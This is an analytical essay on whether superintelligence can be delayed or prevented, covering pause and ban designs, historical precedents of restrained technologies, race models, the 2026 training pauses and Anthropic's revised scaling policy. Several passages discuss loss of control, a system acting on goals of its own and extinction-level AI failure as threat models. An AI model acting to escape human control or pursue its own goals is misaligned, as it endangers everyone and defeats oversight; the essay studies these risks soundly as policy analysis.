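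These problems affect some kinds of pause more than others. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he says that any company's lead is currently only a few months. That might cover the 3.6 months of fastest progress, but not the 1.3 years that he often recommends.

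A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to exempt the military or to stay in force after it has stopped being useful. An international ban could remove the military exemption if inspectors can verify compliance, but they might need intrusive powers, and if the ban lasted too long, the work could not continue anywhere. If the inspections are weak, the least cooperative countries carry on in secret.

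Bostrom also describes a smaller agreement for the case where American and Chinese projects are equally close to building dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Such a pause would avoid much of the danger of a permanent ban, and neither country would have to give up a lead. But before the pause began, researchers would need to know which safety problems they meant to solve during it.

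## Will superintelligence be built whatever anyone decides?

Every plan to wait for safer AI depends on somebody being able to wait. People who call superintelligence inevitable deny this, but they may mean any of four things:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Someone will build it eventually.
3. Someone will build it soon.
4. No decision by anyone can change when or how someone builds it.

A pause or a ban is pointless only if no decision can change when or how superintelligence arrives. Most of the evidence people offer for inevitability supports a weaker claim.

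Human brains show that physical things can be intelligent, which is a good reason to think machines can be too. But people never build most of the machines they could. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads.

Even if someone will eventually build superintelligence, decisions can still affect when. Suppose the chance that someone builds it is 10 percent each year, and that laws could cut this to 1 percent. Someone is almost certain to build it within a thousand years either way. At 10 percent a year, it will probably exist within seven years. At 1 percent, it would take about 69 years for the chance that it has been built to pass 50 percent, and most people now alive would be dead by then.

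The claim that superintelligence will come soon rests on different evidence. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026) argues that some progress is "already locked in" because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities to train future systems. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is probably right about the next few years, since the owners of expensive data centres want to use them. But they could use them to run existing models, and the progress they have paid for may stop short of superintelligence.

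### Will someone build it eventually?

The most careful argument that someone will build superintelligence comes from Bostrom (2009), who proposes the "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity*. He suggests that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

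His reason is that people can get a capability without trying hard to get it. Even if nobody funds the obvious line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make the capability achievable with very little effort, or someone may reach it indirectly. Yudkowsky's lone programmer, who builds AI at home once computers are cheap enough, is an example.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might never develop a capability they could reach, even though they kept developing other things. A permanent ban on superintelligence while other technology kept advancing would be a counterexample of the second kind. So the conjecture can't be used to prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who expects the ban to last already thinks the conjecture is false.

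The argument that superintelligence will be built anyway assumes that technological development continues. A nuclear war or a world government hostile to science could end that development before anyone built superintelligence, but few people would choose either as a way to avoid the danger.

The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular machines. If biologists learn to stop ageing without superintelligence, people will have obtained that capability anyway. This gives some hope to those who want narrower AI tools instead. But outthinking people at nearly everything looks like an important basic capability in its own right, and only superintelligence or something very close to it could provide that.

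Bostrom accepts that decisions can make a difference. He says that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that the results may depend on the order in which they arrive, on laws and on individual choices. He also points out that people who obtain a capability need not use it. Several countries have had nuclear weapons for decades without using them in a war. Choosing not to use superintelligence may offer less protection, because a system with goals of its own might act without anyone deciding to use it.

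### If one inventor stops, will another carry on?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that different people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions do not depend on particular inventors and become inevitable once their preconditions are in place.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this argument to AI in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all the work in the economy. They point out that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train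 a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

A list of coincidences doesn't show how common they are, but Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that counted them more systematically. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5 percent. A study of protein structures solved between 1999 and 2017 found that separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9 percent of cases. For American patents, the figure is at most about 0.02 percent.

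If the chance that someone else makes a given discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody else makes it in the next twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. So most discoveries are far from inevitable, at least within a generation.

The most important ideas may be different. More teams work on a protein if they can tell beforehand that its structure will matter. Clancy supposes that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, which leaves only a 12 percent chance that nobody finds it in twenty years. He concludes that several people are likely to discover an idea independently if its importance is clear in advance. The importance of superintelligence is very clear in advance, so if one AI company closed tomorrow, others would probably carry on.

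This is good evidence that a single company or scientist cannot prevent superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence that governments cannot, because nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult. When many people are trying to invent the same thing, holding it back takes a broad agreement, but such an agreement can make a large difference. Suppose ten groups each have a 1 percent chance of building superintelligence in any year. The chance that none of them does so in twenty years is about 13 percent. This rises to only 16 percent if one group stops, but to 67 percent if an agreement stops eight.

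### Profit and military power

Barnett and colleagues think no agreement could hold because advanced AI would be too useful. A country that refused it would fall far behind others, and a company selling tools for human workers would lose to one selling machines that could replace them. They expect full automation to arrive whatever people choose, although they do not claim in their essay that superintelligence must follow.

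Barnett and colleagues answer the counterexample of nuclear power by pointing out that countries can easily give up a technology when they have good substitutes. A country without nuclear power stations can burn gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no good substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues think AI that could replace human workers would be more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power.

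They also mention three attempts at control that failed. Catholic monarchies tried to censor the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. But in all three cases the technology already existed, and governments were trying to stop it from spreading. These examples suggest that superintelligence would be very hard to control after somebody had built it and others could copy the software. They are weaker evidence about whether governments could prevent the first one from being built.

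Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, though they support both sides. Governments failed to prevent the first bomb, but most of the countries that could build one have not, and Grace counts this as one of the world's more impressive feats of coordination. Partial success may not be enough for AI, because the first superintelligence might kill everyone even if only a few countries had one.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is an exception, but they reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. This reply is fair, but it narrows their claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. People who think superintelligence would probably kill its makers deny that it would bring such an advantage.

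They concede that barriers may delay a technology. If barriers can delay superintelligence too, people can affect when it arrives, and the strongest version of the inevitability claim is false. They oppose delay because they expect automation to bring cures and great wealth, but that bears on whether people should delay superintelligence, not on whether they can.

Their claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order is more ambitious, and they support it mostly with history. Spain and the Aztecs, for instance, had both developed irrigation, money and professional armies before they met. Such similarities show that people facing the same problems often find the same solutions. But they are compatible with technologies arriving centuries earlier or later, and a difference of even ten years could matter for safety research. Luke Drago, co-founder of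 the company Workshop Labs, replied to the essay that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

### Technologies people have held back

Grace argues that people often slow valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without opposition, people can be slow to take up a very valuable idea. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

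A list like this can mislead because it is often hard to tell whether people resisted a technology or just did not find it useful, a doubt Grace herself raises about some weapons. AI Impacts, a research group she belongs to, has therefore tried to study clearer cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it might harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, examined three of these cases, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses the results.

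One example is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, such as by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments that would show whether it is safe, and opponents have then cited the lack of safety evidence. According to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, someone proposed the idea in 1974, but informal disapproval held back research until 2006, when a respected scientist who edited a major climate journal broke the taboo. Two years later, scientists were publishing more than twenty times as many papers on the subject.

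Nuclear power shows how rules can slow a technology without banning it. Safety regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, so companies built fewer of them and had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply. Italy banned nuclear power, while France continued to use it. Italy's ban is a poor precedent for superintelligence, because Italy could avoid most of the dangers it feared without persuading France to ban nuclear power too.

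The third case is human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But the first such trial for a Covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. AI Impacts attributes this partly to regulators' incentives, because they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. An AI regulator might be cautious for the same reason.

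AI Impacts admits that these cases leave a large doubt, because society would have gained if people had acted, but it isn't clear that the people who could have acted would have gained much themselves. A vaccine company would not have earned trillions of dollars by ending the pandemic a month sooner. People may find it easier to hold back when most of the reward would go to others.

Other cases come closer to the competition between countries that drives AI. Grace cites germline editing, which changes the genes that children inherit. Countries might expect an advantage from healthier or cleverer citizens, yet hardly any have pursued it, even without a formal agreement not to. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But any advantage from edited children would take decades to appear, so Barnett and colleagues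 could give the same answer they give for cloning.

Nuclear tests offered more immediate military benefits. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, though they went on testing underground for decades. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never come into force, but North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. It helped that large explosions can be detected from far away because they shake the ground. The main nuclear powers had also tested many times already and knew that their weapons worked, so they were giving up improvements, which is much easier than giving up the weapons themselves.

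Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. Most countries renounced them in a convention that came into force in 1975, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret programme for well over a decade. The convention had no inspectors. AI Impacts gives Soviet research as its best example of a government secretly doing what nearly everyone condemned.

Biologists have also tried to stop a danger before it exists. In December 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria. Opponents of superintelligence want this kind of early restraint, but nobody has yet been able to make such bacteria, so nobody has had a real opportunity to break the agreement.

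### How does AI compare?

The table compares these cases on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| Technology | Profit for the developer | Military value | Can outsiders detect it? | Who could do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germline editing | Modest so far | Little for decades | With difficulty | Many laboratories |
| Nuclear tests | None | High | Yes, if the explosion is large | A few countries |
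| Biological weapons | None | Uncertain | With difficulty | Many countries |
| Geoengineering | Small for any one developer | Little | Yes, on a large scale | Many rich countries |
| Superintelligence | Potentially enormous | Potentially enormous | Probably, while it needs huge data centres | A few companies at present |

Judged by profit and military value, AI is harder to restrain than any of the others. Its developers can also keep much of what they earn. Anthropic, for example, had more to gain than any company ever did from a challenge trial. It raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

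AI is also a much larger and older field than geoengineering was when scientists made it taboo. Many researchers have built careers on it, so disapproval from colleagues may have less effect. But a few companies do most of the leading work, and they depend on scarce chips that somebody has to make, sell and power. A regulator can find a huge data centre more easily than a secret biology laboratory.

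Inspectors would have to find data centres and then check what the chips inside were doing. AI Impacts points out that it may be hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. If developers later learn to build superintelligence with far fewer chips, AI could become as hard to police as biological weapons while remaining much more profitable.

The most serious difference between superintelligence and these precedents is how many failures people can tolerate. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger. But a rule that prevents nine superintelligences out of ten might prevent hardly any of the danger, because the tenth could be enough to cause extinction. The precedents show that people can slow a tempting technology, but most of them fall short of what an extinction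 risk requires.

### When do rivals race?

Rivals will not necessarily race for an enormous prize if winning it might kill them. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build something. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. If there is no danger, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. The table gives a player's average result.

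| | The other builds | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

Each player should now do whatever she expects the other to do. If both abstain or both build, neither has a reason to change her mind.

How far this result extends depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Building alone is worth

9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*,

which is better than nothing only if *p* is below 45 percent. If both players build, each gets −1 − 10*p*, which is better than losing ten units as long as *p* is below 90 percent. So both will build if the risk is below 45 percent, and neither will if it is above 90 percent. Between those figures, it depends on what they expect of each other.

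Grace warns that her numbers are invented, and under them extinction is no worse than defeat by a rival. If extinction is instead a loss of 100 units and defeat is still a loss of ten, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*, so a player who expects the other to abstain should abstain too once the risk is above about 8 percent. But a player who expects the other to build should still build at any risk below 90 percent, because the other player has already exposed them both to the disaster, and in this game a second builder does not make it more likely.

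Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent and Irving's of about 50 percent both fall between 8 and 90 percent. For people who accept such estimates, superintelligence may be inevitable only if they believe it is. A government that is sure its rivals will never stop has a reason to race, which gives them a reason to race too. If each could see that the others had stopped, none would want to start again.

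This restraint is fragile if developers disagree about the danger. A company that puts the risk at 5 percent will build no matter what others do. A company that puts it at 50 percent would stop if everyone else did, but it will build too once it expects the first company to continue. Grace hopes that better information will spread, since no rational person wants to build something that is likely to kill them. But AI developers have heard the warnings for years and still disagree, and those least worried about the risk can start a race on their own.

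### The pauses of 2026

By late 2026 two leading companies had shown that they could stop, at least for a while. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Anthropic wanted its next model to meet a higher safety standard than the company could then achieve. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News. The company moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and planned to move more than 100 other employees. Amodei said it would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January.

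Anthropic's delay is direct evidence against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. The company announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to please and rivals that might overtake it. But the delay was short, smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time. If safety work reduces a 50 percent risk by 10 percent a year, six more weeks of it reduce the risk by only about half a percentage point. The delay might not change when superintelligence arrives if another company was going to build it first.

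A longer pause would require companies to act together, which may be illegal. In September, a new antitrust lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had coordinated to slow AI development and might have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Even if the claim fails in court, the threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to avoid promising one another that they will stop.

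A government can impose rules that competing companies may not agree to among themselves. Amodei has proposed a US federal law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and would let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous. He argued that some companies would not comply with voluntary measures.

The American government has been willing to supervise AI companies but not to slow them down. President Trump refused to slow AI development in September, and his administration instead persuaded leading companies to sign a voluntary accord. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The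 controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These measures could make a launch safer, and the auditors might one day help enforce a limit. None of the announced dates is a deadline for stopping or delaying training.

The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks about AI. These could help each government learn what the other would accept, which matters if neither would stop unless the other did. But agreeing to talk does not commit either government to limit training, let alone in a way that inspectors could verify.

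Trump's refusal makes a long pause less likely in the near future. It is weaker evidence that a long pause is impossible, because another president could reverse his decision. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable might answer that the pressure to compete will lead every president to decide the same way. That may be true, but governments have had only a few years to consider the question, and in that time the heads of two leading companies went from racing to asking for limits.

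### How long could people hold out?

Grace thinks people who worry about AI often treat a temporary delay as worthless. This is a mistake for anyone who hopes to use the time. Scher and colleagues, for instance, want a temporary ban, so they don't need to show that nobody will ever build superintelligence.

A ban would need a yearly chance of failure of about 0.35 percent to have a 90 percent chance of lasting thirty years. Few international agreements have been that reliable, and a ban may become harder to maintain as computers get cheaper. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 1 percent and grows by a tenth each year, the ban has less than a one-in-five chance of lasting thirty years.

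Better training methods could weaken a limit on computing as much as cheaper chips could. If every year researchers halved the computing needed to build superintelligence, a limit set at a thousandth of what it would take today would stop working in about ten years. A government could lower the limit as methods improved, but it would soon be restricting ordinary computers. Restricting research on training methods, as Scher and colleagues propose, would help, but research is much harder to monitor than chips.

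Permanent prevention is logically possible. If the yearly chance of failure began at 2 percent and fell by a twentieth each year, the total chance that the ban ever failed would be only about a third. Enforcement would have to improve faster than the technology for evading it, and keep doing so for generations. A lasting change in what people want might have the same effect, just as hardly anyone today would revive human sacrifice even if no police were there to stop them. The precedents of the past century give little evidence that governments could keep up such enforcement, and too little time has passed to tell whether people's wishes would change.

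## If others will build it anyway, does that justify building it?

Suppose that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides. It does not follow that a particular company should build it too, just as someone who knows that thieves will rob a house has no reason to rob it first. Safe triggering, which the Singularity Institute defended in 2010, could also mean doing safety research, inspecting other people's systems or campaigning for laws. To get from inevitability to building, a company needs further premises:

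1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever we do.
2. We would build it more safely than our rivals.
3. We would still be safer after years of competing with them.
4. Our joining the race would not make it much more dangerous.

Therefore we should try to build it first.

### What joining can gain

All the numbers in this example are invented. If a careful company stays out, one of its rivals will launch superintelligence with a 30 percent risk of killing everyone. The careful company could launch with a risk of 15 percent, and if it joins, it has a 40 percent chance of being first. The total risk is then

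0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 24 percent.

Joining lowers the risk by six points if nobody else changes what they do. If the extra competition makes everyone less careful, joining helps only if it adds less than six points to everyone's risk. If the pressure to keep up raises the company's own risk from 15 to 25 percent, the total is 28 percent, so joining lowers the risk by only two points, before counting any effect on the others.

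The calculation so far assumes that staying out prevents nothing. If staying out created a 10 percent chance that nobody would build superintelligence, its risk would be 0.9 × 30 = 27 percent, and the margin would shrink to three points. With a 20 percent chance, the margin would disappear. The argument therefore holds only if superintelligence is nearly certain to be built anyway, unless a world without it would be dangerous too.

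Joining may also bring the launch forward. If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year and the launch comes two years sooner because of competition, the 24 percent risk rises to 24 ÷ 0.9², or 29.6 percent, which is almost as high as if the company had stayed out.

The effect on total risk also depends on which rival the company beats. Suppose the 30 percent is an average of two equally likely winners, one with a risk of 15 percent and the other 45 percent. The total risk falls to 18 percent if all the newcomer's wins come at the expense of the riskier rival, but stays at 30 percent if they all come at the expense of the safer one. A company that grows by hiring the most safety-minded people away from its competitors could end up closer to the second case.

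### How another competitor changes the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects precautions when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

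Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams have no reason to make further cuts when the gain equals the loss, which happens when

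*s* = μ/(*en*),

or when *s* is 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

The table applies the model's formulas to a race where μ is 2 and *e* is 1. In this race, the most capable possible team's advantage over the least capable is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Four teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% |
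| Only its own capability | 33% | 60% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% | 67% |

The fifth team adds about 6 to 10 points, enough to use up the whole margin in the earlier example. Armstrong and his co-authors found, however, that extra teams can make the race slightly safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

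All the teams in the model are equally willing to cut corners, so it cannot show what a more principled fifth team would do. But it gives a reason to doubt the third premise, because a team that would take every precaution if it had no rivals takes fewer once it has to compete.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak can make up for it by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will do the same. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a comfortable lead makes the leader safe. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that it usually helps if firms can quickly detect when a rival stops is consistent with this, because learning that a rival has stopped removes a reason to hurry, and teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot stop.

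Less enmity makes every version of the race safer. When five teams race without knowing any team's capability, lowering enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. On this model, a careful group might do more good by joining an existing project than by starting another. The model also suggests that a careful builder becomes less careful if it is convinced that a rival's victory would be catastrophic. Amodei's first reason for not stopping, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, is a belief of this kind.

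### When governments race

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence argue that the first country to have it will gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument but argue that it makes racing a mistake.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. If Chinese spies could steal the work instead, China might not need to attack, but the United States would lose its lead. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the United States succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their fellow citizens as well as foreign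 armies, and the country might lose the democracy it had raced to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race anyway. Suppose American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that if they abstain, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build. But if a Chinese system would also carry a 10 percent risk of loss of control, abstaining exposes humanity to only a 2 percent risk (0.2 × 10 percent). Building would therefore make the risk to humanity five times as great, even though the officials would consider their country safer.

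Katzke and Futerman think both governments would prefer that neither built superintelligence. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both abstain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the other side abstains. The expected payoff is 10*q* for abstaining and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing, so abstaining is better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even imperfect inspections could give each side that much confidence.

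These payoffs are invented, and the result depends on them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would abstain. A government confident that it could control the system might well value racing alone that highly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but their argument holds only if governments see the danger.

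Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can help make it so, as in Grace's game. In the original example, both governments race if each thinks the other has only a 5 percent chance of abstaining, and both abstain if each thinks the chance is 50 percent.

The belief also affects what people prepare for. Officials who think a treaty is hopeless will not train inspectors or develop ways to monitor chips, which makes a treaty harder to enforce. A careful company that joins because it thinks the race is inevitable gives its competitors one more rival to worry about. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which would give China and Russia reason to fear an American project.

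### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A company might admit that joining does nothing to lower the risk, but argue that it does no harm either because someone else would take its place. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considers this excuse along with others that make a single person's act seem unimportant. He observes that most of us don't take it very seriously in particular cases, but he finds it very hard to refute, especially for someone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

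Glover has a better answer to a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that we should hold each bandit responsible for a share of the total harm. By the same principle, an engineer who adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction causes 80,000 deaths on average in a world of eight billion people.

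This argument does not work for someone the company could easily replace. If an equally good engineer takes the job a week later, the first engineer's refusal does not change the risk. But replacements are rarely so exact, and a refusal can have other effects. Glover points out that people who act on their own moral judgement make it easier for others to resist social pressure.

People may also misuse the excuse. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover considers whether people would rationalise terrible behaviour by claiming it made no difference, and whether to keep the idea secret from most of them. Secrecy would not help much with AI, because the people who have to judge whether their company makes things worse often own its shares and so stand to gain from the excuse.

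Other philosophers deny that only consequences matter. Earlier notes for the same course, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), include the reply that acting unfairly is wrong even if it burdens no one. One can say the same about complicity. Bernard Williams described a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought the other chemist's willingness did not settle the question, because we have a special responsibility for what we do ourselves.

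A careful AI company has a weaker excuse than the chemist in one respect. The chemist can do some good by working slowly, but the company has to keep up with its rivals if it wants to influence them or win.

But the company also has far more lives to consider. If joining lowered the risk of extinction from 30 to 24 percent, staying out would mean 480 million more deaths on average, and the company could hardly justify that by its wish not to be involved. If joining did not lower the risk, the company could not defend joining in this way. The fact that someone else would build superintelligence anyway may answer an objection to taking part, but it gives no positive reason to do so.

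### Anthropic's reasons for building

Anthropic claims to do more than take the place of a worse developer. Amodei says the company was founded to reduce the risk from the whole industry's AI, not just its own. He calls its method a "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and pressuring competitors to copy them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

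If this works, it greatly strengthens the case for joining, because the company would do some good even if it never won. In the worked example, lowering the rivals' risk from 30 to 25 percent would reduce the total risk to 21 percent.

There is some evidence that this strategy works. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that the ideas behind these frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the similarity of the frameworks does not show how much safer a launch would be. Amodei also admits to a "real tension", because the strategy works best for the leading company, and being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy overall.

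Anthropic's own framework later became less strict. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened.

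Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay very capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival leads the frontrunner to cut its precautions.

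Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, it found that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to prove that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

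The first and third reasons are good grounds for rewriting the policy, since a company shouldn't promise what it cannot measure or do. But a company that finds it cannot make its models safe enough could also stop, as the old promise required. The executive's argument is that building is justified because others will build anyway, and it is only as strong as its premises about Anthropic's effect on the race.

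A promise to be careful if others are careful may help rivals trust one another. Katzke and Futerman explain that a credible promise can lead both sides to cooperate, but they think no realistic promise between governments would be strong enough when a country's survival is at stake, and they rely on inspections instead. Anthropic's promise is weak too, because a single reckless competitor releases the company from it, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold. In April 2026 the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which does not oblige it to pause. That statement remains in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

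The company used that freedom in November, when it delayed training its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei acknowledged "costly delays". But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that investors would punish even a short delay.

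Critics think Anthropic has already made the race worse. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that some argued it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and the Center for AI Safety had organised a coalition that declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The critics deny the fourth premise, and some also deny the second.

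Amodei responds by proposing a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more powerful model to help create the next one. Anthropic itself will try 14 days. If safety requires the longer wait, then by its own standard Anthropic is being less careful than it should be because it has rivals. That may still be better than having no careful company in the race, but the third premise depends on such compromises staying small.

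### Could safety work make a failure worse?

A company that joins to make AI safer also assumes that safety work helps. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) question this with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so refusing is kinder.

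Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work means that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make matters worse.

Therefore we should not do safety work.

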